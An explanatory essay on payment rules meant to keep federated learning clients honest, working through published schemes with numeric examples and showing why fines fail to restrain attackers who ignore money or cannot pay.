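# Payments for honest federated learning clients, and attackers who ignore them

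## Federated learning, payments and three kinds of participant

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data locally and sends a central server only an update, a proposed change to the model's parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for mobile phones, where people's photos and typed messages would make excellent training data but are often too private to upload. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reported in their survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that Google went on to use it in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in recognising "Hey Siri". They distinguish this cross-device setting, with up to ten billion phones or sensors, from a cross-silo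 setting, in which between two and a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train together. The difference matters for security because one hostile bank among five can take part in every round, whereas one hostile phone among millions may have no effect.

Federated learning depends on clients sending updates that accurately reflect their data, and they may have reasons not to. Firms that compete for the same customers gain when a rival's model is poor. A hospital with unusual patients would like the shared model to fit those patients first. Some researchers have therefore proposed payment rules, which set what each client pays or receives based on the updates that all of them sent. The designer of a rule tries to make an honest update the most profitable one. This may well work on a firm that cares about money, but its effect on a client that only wants to damage the model is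 much less clear.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some clients and sends them the current model. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. Each client trains the model on its own data, usually for several passes, and returns the resulting change. The server combines these changes into one, a step called aggregation, applies the result to the model and starts again. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical application on phones uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, over one to ten days in total.

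The standard aggregation rule is a weighted average. Write θ for the model's parameters, Δₖ for the update from client k, nₖ for the number of training examples that client holds and n for the total across the clients in the round. Then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k .$$

If a model has a single parameter, currently at 2, and three clients have 100, 300 and 600 examples, the clients' weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If they send changes of +1.0, +0.5 and −0.2, the weighted average is 0.10 + 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.13, and the parameter moves to 2.13.

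Now suppose the first client wants the parameter to be 5. The other two contribute 0.03 between them, so the first must supply the remaining 2.97. Its weight is 0.1, so it sends +29.7, and the new value is exactly 5. The client with the least data has set the model by itself, and it needed only a reasonable estimate of what the others would send.

### Why the server cannot recognise an honest update

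An update of 29.7 among updates near 1 is easy to spot, and a server can cap it or switch to robust aggregation, which limits how far a minority can move the result. Smaller manipulations are harder to catch because the server receives only the update, with no record of how the client computed it. A client that controls its own software can skip training altogether. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason manipulating updates is a stronger attack than corrupting training data. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) traced the weakness to the design, which prevents the server from seeing how clients produce their updates in order to keep their data private.

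The server also can't compare each update with the rest and treat outliers as dishonest, because clients hold different data and their honest updates differ too. Someone who types in a regional dialect will send an honest update that is far from the average.

Many designs add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This protects privacy but makes updates harder to check, since Avent and colleagues count among its limits that it cannot force clients to submit well-formed inputs. It also complicates payments, because charging each client according to its own update requires either a server that can read that update or further cryptography. In practice, the server can often read individual updates. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, found that more than half of the nine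 industrial platforms they examined lack secure aggregation. Seven had no stated security guarantee, and most relied on plain averaging.

### Three kinds of harm

The crudest attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. The attacker sends updates that pull the model away from good solutions, so everyone gets a worse model or training never converges. Security researchers call this an untargeted attack.

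A client can also steer the model towards its own interest without wishing to hurt anyone. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with four clients and one parameter, x. Each client has a target, the value of x at which its own loss is lowest: 0 for client 1, 1 for client 2, 2 for client 3 and 0.5 for client 4. Client 3's loss rises three times as steeply as the others'. Honest training settles at x = 1.25, but if client 1 triples every gradient it sends, training settles at about 0.94. Calculated from the paper's loss functions, client 1's loss then falls from 1.56 to 0.88, while client 3's rises from 3.69 to 5.39. Clients 2 and 4 also gain a little, and the average loss rises only from 2.47 to 2.62. A server that tracked only the average would detect a slightly worse model, but not that client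 3 was the only client worse off.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs. Avent and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels green cars as birds but gets everything else right, so it passes the usual accuracy tests. Bagdasaryan and colleagues first showed how to plant backdoors through the updates participants send, and found that one participant in one round could be enough.

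The boundaries between these harms are partly a matter of degree, since a backdoor triggered by a common enough input amounts to a loss of accuracy. Researchers also dispute how much danger deployed systems face. When Chen and colleagues re-ran well-known attacks with randomly chosen clients and uneven devices, several became less effective or visibly damaged ordinary performance. They also calculated that, under some older assumptions, an attacker must control 71 of 100 clients to have a 99% probability of controlling at least four of the ten drawn at random each round. This suggests that attacks needing several accomplices in each round are hard to carry out, but it is less reassuring about attacks that need only one, or about a consortium of five banks that doesn't select participants at random.

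### The vocabulary of incentives

Payment rules come from mechanism design, the branch of game theory that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that lead self-interested players to produce it. Five terms recur, and an example of three hospitals training a model together can illustrate them.

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one client. Chakarov and colleagues write it as

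$$U_i = R_i(\theta) - p_i ,$$

where Rᵢ is the reward that client i draws from the final model and pᵢ is its total payment. A hospital that values the model at €50,000 and pays €10,000 has a utility of €40,000.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each client, in which no client can gain by changing only its own strategy. If any hospital that exaggerated its updates would gain €5,000 but pay €8,000 more in penalties, honesty by every hospital is a Nash equilibrium. The definition does not cover two hospitals that change their strategies together, and a game can have several equilibria, including some in which clients are dishonest.

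A payment rule is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is a client's best choice under stated assumptions, usually that everyone else reports honestly. Many results hold only approximately. For example, if a hospital could gain at most €20 by lying, the rule is incentive-compatible to within €20.

Voluntary participation means that a client does better by joining than by staying out, even counting penalties. For example, a hospital might gain €40,000 from the shared model but only €30,000 from a model it trains alone. Budget balance means that the payments sum to zero. If one hospital pays €6,000, the other two receive €3,000 each. The server keeps nothing, so its operator has no financial reason to find fault with clients.

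All of this depends on the utility function being right, and real people can behave in ways the designer didn't expect. Azouvi and Hicks (2019) give an example in *SoK*, a survey of game theory in cryptocurrency security. They describe an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini at a nursery that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. The parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later. They did not return to their old habits when the nursery dropped the fine.

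### Byzantine, altruistic and rational clients

According to Azouvi and Hicks, a security engineer plans for an adversary who sets out to break the system, and usually assigns no value to the adversary's success. A game theorist plans for an agent who assigns a value to everything and will give up a goal that takes more to reach than it is worth. Neither assumption alone fits a service that strangers run together.

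Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, met the problem in a backup system whose users, students in a dormitory for example, store copies of each other's files. Any of them might be tempted to save disk space at the others' expense. The existing theory of Byzantine faults, in which a component may output anything at all, counted every departure from the protocol as a fault and needed a limit on the number of faults. With everyone tempted, no such limit was credible. Theories of pure selfishness had the opposite weakness, since a single broken machine could upset them. So the researchers sorted participants into three classes:

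- **Altruistic** participants follow the protocol exactly, even where it would pay to deviate.
- **Rational** participants maximise a known utility function and deviate only if that raises it. The function must include their costs, and the threat of financial sanctions is one of the costs that Aiyer and colleagues list.
- **Byzantine** participants may deviate in any way and for any reason. They may be broken or misconfigured, or they may be maximising some unknown utility function, for instance one that places value on harm to the system or its users.

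The system uses incentives to keep rational participants following the protocol, however many there are. It tolerates at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine participants out of n, or 16 in a group of 50. A trusted authority decides who may join, so that nobody can get around this limit by joining under many names. Aiyer and colleagues also count rational participants who collude as Byzantine, because the incentives work only on participants who act alone.

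A saboteur could be called rational too, given what the saboteur wants. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (Reynouard, Laraki and Gorelkina, 2024) concedes this in a footnote but reserves "rational" for those who maximise their direct payoff from the game. That convention is useful here because the direct payoff is the part that a payment rule can change. Some of the federated learning literature, including Chen and colleagues, uses "Byzantine attack" only for an attack on overall accuracy. In the older and wider sense, a Byzantine client might also plant a backdoor or simply have a faulty memory chip.

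### A client that ignores the money

The utility formula above gives a unit of money the same weight as a unit of reward from the model. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, make this an explicit condition of their payment scheme: all players must value money equally, and on the same scale as their reward. Relaxing the condition takes one extra symbol, a money weight w for how much a client values one unit of payment relative to one unit of effect on the model:

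$$U_i = R_i(\theta) - w\,p_i .$$

A payment-indifferent attacker is a client whose reward comes from harming or steering the model and whose w is zero or close to it. In the scheme of Aiyer and colleagues, it is a Byzantine participant of the kind that values harm, and unlike a broken phone, it acts with a purpose.

A hostile client is not necessarily payment-indifferent. The competitors that Dorner and colleagues model want the other players' models to be bad, and without penalties they would distort their updates without limit. But they also give money its full weight, so a large enough penalty stops them. Players described as "malicious" may care about money too. *SettleFL* (2026), a protocol for settling rewards on a blockchain, includes a proof that honesty is a Nash equilibrium, which compares an honest player with a "malicious" one. The malicious player's utility is its reward minus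 its transaction costs and the stake (money deposited to take part) that it forfeits. Because this player minds losing its deposit, it is rational in the sense used here, even though it is called malicious.

A typical guarantee for a payment rule is therefore conditional. If the other clients report honestly, and client i maximises its reward minus its payment, then client i's best update is the honest one, or close to it. A payment-indifferent attacker does not meet the second condition. Its presence raises two separate issues that are easily confused. The first is whether the remaining clients still have a reason to be honest. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a rule that pays clients for agreeing with their peers, and proves that, for two equally common labels and symmetric errors, honest clients keep their incentive as long as fewer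 than half of all clients are malicious. The proof allows the malicious clients to flip every label they report and does not rely on payments to deter them. The second issue is whether a guarantee that assumes clients care about money limits the update that a client with w = 0 will send, or the effect of that update on the model.

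## How payment rules make honest updates the best choice

A payment rule works by making a dishonest update cost a client more than it earns. The designer therefore needs an upper limit on what a client can gain by cheating, and a charge above that limit. Gains and charges can be compared only on a common scale, so the rules of Dorner, Chakarov, and Chen and Wang all assume clients with a money weight of w = 1. The rules differ mainly in the reason they assume a client would cheat.

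### Rivals who share an estimate

Dorner and colleagues begin with a simple learning task, estimating an average. N firms each hold measurements of the same quantity, such as how much a customer spends per visit, and want to know its true mean μ. Each firm is supposed to send the average of its own measurements to the server, which averages the messages and returns the result. If a firm working alone has an expected squared error of s², sharing reduces it to s²/N when every firm is honest.

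The firms compete for customers, however, and each gains when the others' estimates are poor. Firm i's reward is

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \|\theta_j - \mu\|^2 - \lambda_i \|\theta_i - \mu\|^2 ,$$

where θⱼ is firm j's final estimate and λᵢ is the weight firm i gives to its own accuracy relative to the damage it does to others. A firm can distort its message by adding random noise of size α, a fixed shift b, or both. It knows what it added and subtracts this from the server's answer, so its own estimate does not suffer. A rival that relies fully on the server's average sees its expected squared error rise by α²/N². The rival can defend itself by giving its own data more weight.

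This defence never removes the incentive to cheat. As long as a rival gives the shared average any weight, adding more noise does more damage to the rival and no harm to the cheating firm. The rival should always give the average some weight, because even a very noisy average contains some information. Each firm could therefore gain by adding more noise, whatever finite amount the firms are already adding. As a result, the game has no Nash equilibrium in which all distortions are finite, and sharing becomes useless.

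Real firms might hesitate to send absurd values, and the result changes if the noise is capped. If no firm can add noise larger than A, and none adds a shift, every firm adds exactly A. For ten firms with s² = 1, the paper's formula gives each firm an error of 0.18 when A = 1 and 0.53 when A = 3. The error would be 0.10 if all the firms were honest and 1 if each worked alone. Competition therefore removes part of the benefit of sharing, and it removes more when firms are willing to add more noise.

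### A fine for distance from the average

The remedy is to fine each firm C times the squared distance between its message mᵢ and the average message m̄, and to divide each fine equally among the other firms. Firm i's net payment is

$$p_i = C\,\|m_i - \bar m\|^2 - \frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\|m_j - \bar m\|^2 .$$

Suppose three firms send 10, 11 and 15, and C = 1. The average is 12, so the fines are 4, 1 and 9. After redistribution, the firm that sent 10 receives 1, the firm that sent 11 receives 5.5 and the firm that sent 15 pays 6.5. The server can calculate these amounts from the messages without knowing the true mean. The idea comes from peer prediction, a way of paying online reviewers according to how well their ratings predict those of others. Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement, the 2026 rule that pays clients for agreeing with their peers, is also a form of peer prediction.

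How large must C be? If one firm adds noise of size α, three things happen on average:

- The shared average moves by α/N. The rivals' squared errors rise by α²/N², and so does the firm's reward.
- The firm's message moves away from the average by α(N − 1)/N, which raises its fine by C(N − 1)²α²/N².
- The rivals' messages also end up further from the average. Their fines rise, and the firm's share of the increase is Cα²/N².

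The firm's total utility therefore changes by

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\Big[\,1 - C\big((N-1)^2 - 1\big)\Big],$$

which is negative whenever C > 1/((N − 1)² − 1). The minimum is 1/3 for three firms, 0.0125 for ten and about 0.0001 for a hundred. It falls quickly because one firm among many hardly moves the average, while its own distance from the average is nearly the full size of its lie. With only two firms no value of C works, since both messages are always equally far from their average and the fines cancel.

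The argument about noise holds whatever the other firms do. The same calculation works for a fixed shift only if the other firms send no shift of their own. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for every firm to be honest, and each firm's net payment then averages zero. The theorem also assumes that firms know nothing about μ beyond what they can infer from their own data. Firms choose to join if λᵢ exceeds N/(N − 1)², which is about 0.12 for ten firms. Below that level, a firm may prefer to stay out so that its rivals do not benefit from its data.

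Dishonest equilibria also exist. Dorner and colleagues think firms are unlikely to end up in one, because they would have to coordinate on a particular lie. They would also earn less in total than if they were honest, provided every firm cares about its own accuracy at least as much as about harming others (λᵢ ≥ 1). Collusion is a more serious problem, because a group large enough to move the average brings it closer to the group's own messages, which reduces each member's fine.

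The theorem sets a minimum for C but no maximum. A high C has a drawback, however, because an honest firm's payment is zero only on average. The firm pays if its sample happens to be unusual and receives money if its sample is typical. The researchers regard this as unfair to individuals and recommend the rule only for firms, with C as low as possible. They also warn that clients who expect their data to be unusual may stay away, even though such data can be especially valuable to a shared model.

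### A worse model instead of a fine

For clients that cannot or will not exchange money, the paper offers a version in which the server returns less accurate answers to suspicious clients. Client i receives the average plus random noise of size √C times the distance between its message and the average. If it relies fully on that answer, its expected squared error rises by C‖mᵢ − m̄‖², the same amount as the fine.

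This version needs C > 1/(λᵢ(N − 1)² − 1) and λᵢ > 1/(N − 1)². It also needs a condition that earlier versions of the paper left out. The researchers discovered the omission when they used a language model to try to formalise their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A firm that ignores the server's answer and uses only its own data is immune to the added noise. It can then distort its messages without limit and lose nothing by it. The corrected theorem rules this out by capping the weight β that a firm may give to its own data:

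$$\beta_i < 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{C\lambda_i (N-1)^2(1+C)}} .$$

A higher C raises the cap, but it also makes the answers to honest firms noisier, since their messages differ from the average too. With ten firms, s² = 1 and λᵢ = 1, setting C = 0.025 means the theorem covers only firms that give their own data less than 31% of the weight, and an honest firm's error is 0.12. At C = 1, the theorem covers firms that give their own data up to 92% of the weight, but an honest firm's error is 0.55, more than five times what plain averaging among honest firms would give. A monetary fine avoids this trade-off because a firm must pay it even if it ignores the model.

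### From one estimate to many rounds

Training a model takes many rounds, and a distorted update in one round affects all the later ones. The many-round version of the rule uses the same formula for the fine in every round t, but with a separate constant Cₜ for each. The client's reward may be any function of everyone's final losses, as long as the function does not change too abruptly.

The proof compares two training runs that use the same data and random draws and differ only in the noise one client adds. It assumes the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with curvature of at least m. Each later round therefore tends to bring the two models closer together, so the noise changes the final loss by at most an amount proportional to α. The fine grows with α². For example, if a client can gain at most 0.02α and pays 2α², no α above 0.01 is profitable, and doubling the fine halves this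 threshold.

The result is near-honesty rather than exact honesty. In its best response, a client adds noise of at most

$$\alpha_t \le \frac{8\,L\,L_U\,N}{C_t\,(N-2)\,m\,\sqrt{T+\eta}} ,$$

where L limits how steeply the loss can change, L_U limits how strongly the client's reward responds to it, T is the number of rounds and η is a constant from the learning-rate schedule. The bound holds whatever the other clients do. By choosing Cₜ, the server's operator can make the remaining noise as small as desired. The gap to the best possible loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/(NT), the same rate as in honest training.

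The assumptions are stronger than for estimating an average. Clients must use fresh data in every round and fix their noise levels in advance. They may add only random noise, so the theorem does not cover clients who steer the model towards a particular result. The effect of a shift in a chosen direction depends on the model's current state, which makes it much harder to analyse.

Training a neural network is not a bowl-shaped problem either, so the researchers tested the rule on two networks. One learned to recognise characters from FeMNIST, which has 817,851 examples by 3,597 writers, each treated as a client. The other judged the sentiment of Twitter posts. Each of the 10,650 rounds used three randomly chosen clients, and a third of all clients added noise. These clients only wanted the shared model to have a high loss, but they also gave full weight to their payments.

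On FeMNIST, noise of size 9 raised the final loss by 0.042, though this figure is less certain because some runs broke down numerically when the noise exceeded 6. A fine with C = 0.00005 was enough to make adding this noise unprofitable. Even at C = 0.0002, when everyone was honest, nine in ten clients paid less than 0.006 over the whole of training, about a seventh of what a cheat could gain without fines. The Twitter model was more fragile, and noise of size 5 raised its loss by 0.079. The rule also worked there, but it needed larger fines and exposed honest clients to much more risk. At the highest setting, C = 0.002, nine in ten clients paid less than 0.034 when everyone was honest, or 43% of the possible gain.

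The researchers also replaced the average on FeMNIST with a median, a common form of robust aggregation that takes the middle value for each parameter. A given amount of noise then did less harm, but clients could do as much damage as before by adding more. They still had a reason to cheat, but fines based on distance from the median made honesty profitable again.

### Clients who exaggerate

Clients that do not compete may still have a reason to lie. In the setting Chakarov and colleagues studied, each client wants only a low loss on its own data and can shift the model in its favor by exaggerating its updates. When all clients do this, they may all end up worse off. For estimating averages, the researchers found that when there are many clients with large differences between them, every client has a larger error in equilibrium than if all were honest.

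In the earlier example with four clients, client 1 moved the model from x = 5/4 to x = 15/16 by tripling its gradients. The honest gradients at x are 2x, 2(x − 1), 6(x − 2) and 2(x − 0.5). Training settles where they sum to zero, and tripling the first changes the sum from 12x − 15 to 16x − 15.

The payment rule charges for length. In round t, client i pays

$$p_{i,t} = C_t\Big[\|m_{i,t}\|^2 - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\|m_{j,t}\|^2\Big],$$

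the squared length of its own update minus the average squared length of the others', times a constant. The payments sum to zero in every round. Applied to the four clients at x = 5/4, the rule gives these amounts in units of Cₜ, where a negative number means that the client receives money:

| Client | Honest gradient | Payment if all are honest | Payment if client 1 triples its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
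| 1 | 2.5 | −1.33 | 48.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −9.33 | −26.00 |
| 3 | −4.5 | 17.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.5 | −6.67 | −23.33 |

To compare this with the gain from cheating, suppose that training spends 100 rounds at the point where it settles and that C is fixed at 0.002. If client 1 triples its gradient throughout, its loss falls by 0.68 but its payments rise by 3.83, so cheating leaves it worse off.

Client 3, however, pays in every round although it is honest, because its loss is steeper than the others' and its gradients are therefore longer. With the same 100 rounds and the same C, sending only 90% of its gradient saves it 0.37 in payments and raises its loss by just 0.18. The theorem does not cover this strategy, because it assumes that clients scale their gradients up and never down. The usual justification for this assumption is that a client who understates its gradient loses influence over the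 model. In this example the saving in payments outweighs the lost influence, so a charge high enough to stop exaggeration can encourage understatement.

Under its assumptions, the theorem guarantees two things when everyone else is honest. A client's best update is within a chosen distance ε of the truth, and lying throughout training gains it only a limited amount. The proof resembles the one for noisy rivals. It shows that the reward from distorting an update by a distance d is at most proportional to d, while the payment rises by at least Cₜd². The designer then sets Cₜ so that the payment overtakes the reward at d = ε:

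$$C_t = \frac{\sqrt{2K_t}\,\gamma_t L}{N\varepsilon}, \qquad K_t = \prod_{l=t+1}^{T} 2\,(1 - 2\gamma_l m + \gamma_l^2 H^2).$$

Here γₜ is the learning rate in round t, L limits how quickly the client's reward can change, and m and H are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss. Clients may also add noise or vary their strategy from round to round. They may turn their updates away from the true direction, provided the part pointing in that direction is at least as long as the honest gradient. This restriction matters because the payment depends only on length, so a client that reversed its gradient would pay the same as an honest client.

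The formula would also require enormous charges over thousands of rounds. As the learning rate falls towards zero, each factor in Kₜ approaches 2, so the charge for an early round doubles each time the designer adds about two rounds at the end. For a fixed number of rounds, however, the maximum payment per client and the final model's error both shrink in proportion to 1/N if the differences between clients stay within fixed limits.

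The researchers avoided the problem in their experiments by using a constant C. They combined the data in each of three datasets into three large clients. One client exaggerated its gradients by a fixed factor, and the other two were honest. Without payments, the client benefited from exaggerating when the task was recognising FeMNIST characters or predicting the next letter in Shakespeare's plays. Larger values of C made honesty the better choice. On Twitter posts, exaggeration brought almost no benefit even without payments, so that test provides little evidence about the rule.

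Payments also worked with median aggregation, where exaggeration had less effect, and with standard federated averaging, where clients train for several steps before reporting. In these tests, all other clients were honest, as the theorem requires. The tests do not show what happens when several clients exaggerate at once, or whether any of them would prefer to understate.

### Payments between neighbours

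The rules for rivals and for exaggerating clients both need a server that sees every update. In *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, Chen and Wang (2026) designed a rule for networks without a server. Each participant keeps a copy of the model and exchanges it with its neighbours. In every round, it takes a weighted average of its copy and theirs, then takes a step based on its own gradient.

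Here too, a participant can benefit from exaggerating its gradients. Chen and Wang show that when N participants estimate an average and one multiplies its gradients by a factor a, its squared error eventually becomes (N/(a + N − 1))² times what it would be without the exaggeration. With five participants and a = 3, its squared error falls by about half, while the error across the network rises.

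Neighbours do not see each other's gradients, so the payment has to rely on the models they exchange. For each participant, the rule compares its latest change in parameters with the change before it:

$$\Delta_{i,t} = \|\theta_{i,t+1} - 2\theta_{i,t} + \theta_{i,t-1}\|^2 .$$

In each pair of neighbours, the one with the larger Δ pays the other Cₜ times the difference. Suppose one participant's parameter goes from 2.0 to 1.8 to 1.7. Its changes are −0.2 and −0.1, which differ by 0.1, so its Δ is 0.1² = 0.01. Its neighbour's parameter goes from 2.0 to 1.9 to 1.5. Those changes are −0.1 and −0.4, which differ by 0.3, so the neighbour's Δ is 0.3² = 0.09 and it pays 0.08Cₜ. Both have seen all six numbers and can check the amount, so neither can falsify the payment alone.

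Chen and Wang charge for the difference between successive changes. Charging for the size of each change would be simpler, but the difference separates manipulation from ordinary training more clearly. As the learning rate falls, the part of this difference caused by ordinary training error shrinks much faster than the part caused by manipulation.

Chen and Wang's main advance is to raise Cₜ over time, so that the largest profitable lie shrinks towards zero. If a rule tolerates the same small lie in every round, the gains can add up without limit over a long training run. In their scheme, the learning rate falls as 1/(t + 1)^v and the tolerated lie as δ/(t + 1)^r, where δ is a constant the designer chooses. The possible gain in round t is then at most proportional to δ/(t + 1)^(v+r). Because v + r is greater than 1, the total gain stays finite even if training never ends.

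In their FeMNIST test, v was 0.55 and r was 0.51. The sum of 1/(t + 1)^1.06 over infinitely many rounds is about 17, so the total gain is at most a fixed multiple of δ. If the tolerated lie did not shrink, the sum would reach about 140 after 10,000 rounds and 1,100 after a million. Chakarov and colleagues prove a limit on cheating that also grows with the length of training, a shortcoming Chen and Wang set out to fix.

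They also criticise the rule for rivals because its convergence proof required both a bounded region of permitted parameters and a very low probability that training reaches the region's edge, which are hard to satisfy together over an unlimited training run. This criticism applies to the February 2025 version of the paper by Dorner and colleagues. The current version no longer needs the condition about the edge.

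Training can reach the exact optimum despite some manipulation, but only with a learning rate schedule that makes it slow. For strongly convex losses, the squared error falls as 1/T^v, with v below 2/3. At v = 0.55, reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 4,300 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many at a rate of 1/T. A stricter limit on cheating also requires a higher Cₜ and therefore larger payments, which may discourage some participants from joining, although honest participants' payments tend to zero as training proceeds.

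Chen and Wang tested the rule on FeMNIST and Shakespeare with five participants in a ring, two of whom manipulated their gradients. Without payments, both exaggerating gradients and adding noise increased the manipulators' utility. With a large enough C, honesty was their best choice. When the manipulators chose their most profitable strategy, payments also prevented much of the damage to the model's accuracy. But in that comparison, Cₜ rose much more slowly than the theorem requires, so the tests support the general approach more than the guarantee for endless training.

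The guarantee covers participants who exaggerate their updates or add noise to them for their own benefit. Chen and Wang exclude those who want to disrupt training regardless of their own utility, and note that such participants might even earn money by consistently using very small gradients.

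## Where the guarantee stops

A payment rule can fail to restrain a client because the client does not mind paying or because the rule does not charge for the update the client sends. Chen and Wang set both cases aside. Either can arise without the other, so even a client that cares about money may still find a way to do damage while paying little.

### Adding a money weight

Dorner and colleagues assume that all firms value money equally, so their paper has no money weight. The condition below is therefore new, but it follows from their calculation for rival firms that estimate an average.

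A firm that adds noise of size α raises its reward by α²/N² and its average net payment by C((N − 1)² − 1)α²/N². If it counts each unit of payment as only w units of reward, its utility changes by

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{N^2}\Big[\,1 - wC\big((N-1)^2 - 1\big)\Big].$$

Honesty is the better choice when the bracket is negative, which requires

$$C > \frac{1}{w\big((N-1)^2 - 1\big)} .$$

The same condition applies to a fixed shift if the other firms send no shift of their own. For ten firms, it gives these values:

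| Money weight w | C must exceed | Standard deviation of an honest firm's payment at that C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 1.25 | 1.7 |
| 0.0001 | 125 | 167 |
| 0 | no value works | – |

When w = 0, the bracket equals 1 regardless of the fine, so adding noise always makes the firm better off, just as it would without a payment rule.

Because the bracket does not contain α, the firm adds no noise if its money weight w is above the threshold and as much as it can if w is below. Suppose the designer sets C at 0.025, twice the minimum for ten firms that value money fully. This deters every firm with w above 0.5, but a firm with w = 0.4 behaves as it would without a fine.

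In the rules for many rounds of training, the protection weakens more gradually. Dividing a client's whole utility by w does not change which action it prefers, so a client with money weight w behaves like one that values money fully but whose reward from the model is 1/w times as large. The limits on dishonesty that Dorner, Chakarov, and Chen and Wang prove all rise in proportion to how strongly a client's reward can respond to the model. If C stays the same, a rule that keeps an ordinary client within 0.01 of the truth keeps a client with w = 0.01 only within 1. As w approaches zero, the limit grows without bound.

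The server cannot read w from an update, so the designer has to choose C for the lowest money weight that seems plausible. Choosing C can be difficult even when w = 1. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no strong theoretical candidate for C in non-convex problems, such as training neural networks.

### Why the designer cannot simply raise the fine

A very large C would deter clients that care only a little about money. But it would also raise the payments of honest clients.

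The last column of the table shows the size of this effect when the firms' honest messages follow a normal distribution with variance s² = 1. The standard deviation of an honest firm's net payment is then C√(2(N − 2)/(N − 1)), or about 1.33C for ten firms. Sharing data lowers the firm's expected squared error by 0.9, from 1 to 0.1. A typical payment is nearly twice that improvement at C = 1.25 and about 185 times that improvement at C = 125. The payments still average zero, but a risk-averse firm would do better to work alone.

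The same problem appears in the FeMNIST experiment of Dorner and colleagues. Payments did not affect training there, so an honest client's total payment rises in proportion to C. At C = 0.0002, nine in ten honest clients paid less than 0.006. If C were a hundred times as high, that limit would be 0.6. The heaviest noise tested raised the model's loss by only 0.042, so honest clients would risk paying about 14 times the damage the fine was meant to prevent.

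This comparison is slightly unfair to the rule, because a quarter of that C already made the heaviest noise unprofitable. Starting from the lower value, a hundredfold increase gives 0.15, which is still more than three times the damage. The highest C tested on the Twitter data was 0.002, with a corresponding payment of 0.034. A hundredfold increase in that payment gives 3.4, compared with a loss increase of 0.079.

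Moderate differences in how much clients value money are easier to account for. For a client with w = 0.2, C must be five times as high, which on FeMNIST would mean payments of up to about 0.0075 for nine in ten honest clients. A designer could reasonably accept that as a safety margin. Raising C enough to account for clients that are nearly indifferent to money would leave honest clients worse off than the attack would.

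### Saboteurs who care about money

A fine can deter even a malicious client. In the game between rival firms, a firm that gives no weight to its own accuracy (λ = 0) is a pure saboteur, since it gains only from its rivals' errors. But the condition on C does not depend on λ. With ten firms and w = 1, a C above 0.0125 makes honesty the best choice even for the saboteur, if it takes part.

The saboteur would prefer to stay away. Its nine rivals each have an expected squared error of 0.1 if it joins and reports honestly, but 0.111 if it stays out, because they then have only nine samples to share. The rule therefore removes the saboteur's reason to join, and the others lose only the benefit of its data. A firm with λ = 0 and w = 0 would join and distort its messages without limit.

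In the version without money, the server punishes a suspicious client with noisier answers. This means w has no effect, but the punishment matters only to a client that wants a good answer, and a saboteur may not. For ten firms, C must exceed 0.0125 when λ = 1, 0.14 when λ = 0.1 and 1.6 when λ = 0.02. Once λ falls to 1/81 (about 0.012), no C is large enough.

This suggests that the two versions could protect against different clients. A state-backed company with almost unlimited funds might ignore fines but still want an accurate model. Receiving worse answers could restrain it, as long as it cannot rely too heavily on its own data instead. A small competitor that only wants to hurt its rivals might not care about worse answers but be unable to afford the fines. Neither version restrains a client that is indifferent to both money and the model it receives.

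### Fines that nobody can collect

A client may value money fully and still escape a fine because it cannot pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed a close parallel in liability law, where people and firms cause harm but have too few assets to pay what they owe. Liability resembles a fine equal to the harm, and any part of that fine beyond their assets does not deter them. Shavell (2005) showed that people whose assets at least equal the harm they might cause take part in a risky activity only when its benefits exceed the expected harm, and they take the right amount of care. People with fewer assets take part too often.

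One legal remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. In federated learning, the equivalent is a stake, the deposit that a client forfeits if it owes a fine. If D is the deposit, and the server can take nothing else, then D is the largest loss the rule can impose. If G is the most a client can gain through sabotage, measured in the same units as its reward, deterrence requires

$$wD \geq G .$$

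A company that could gain €5,000 from a rival's poor model needs a deposit of at least €5,000 if w = 1 and at least €500,000 if w = 0.01. If w = 0, no deposit is large enough.

The limit also changes how a fine works for clients with w = 1. In the game with ten firms, let C = 0.025. Noise of size α then gains a firm 0.01α² and costs it 0.02α² on average, so honesty is better at every α. If the server can collect at most 1 unit, the average cost reaches that limit at α ≈ 7, while the gain keeps growing. Above α = 10, the gain exceeds the whole deposit, so the fine deters small lies but leaves the largest ones profitable.

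Rivals would eventually stop relying on an absurd average, so the real gain has a ceiling. But to set the deposit, a designer has to estimate both that ceiling and the lowest plausible w. Setting the deposit high for safety may exclude desirable participants with few assets, a risk Shavell warns about in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. A large bank can lock up half a million euros more easily than a rural hospital can, and few phone owners would deposit anything to improve a keyboard.

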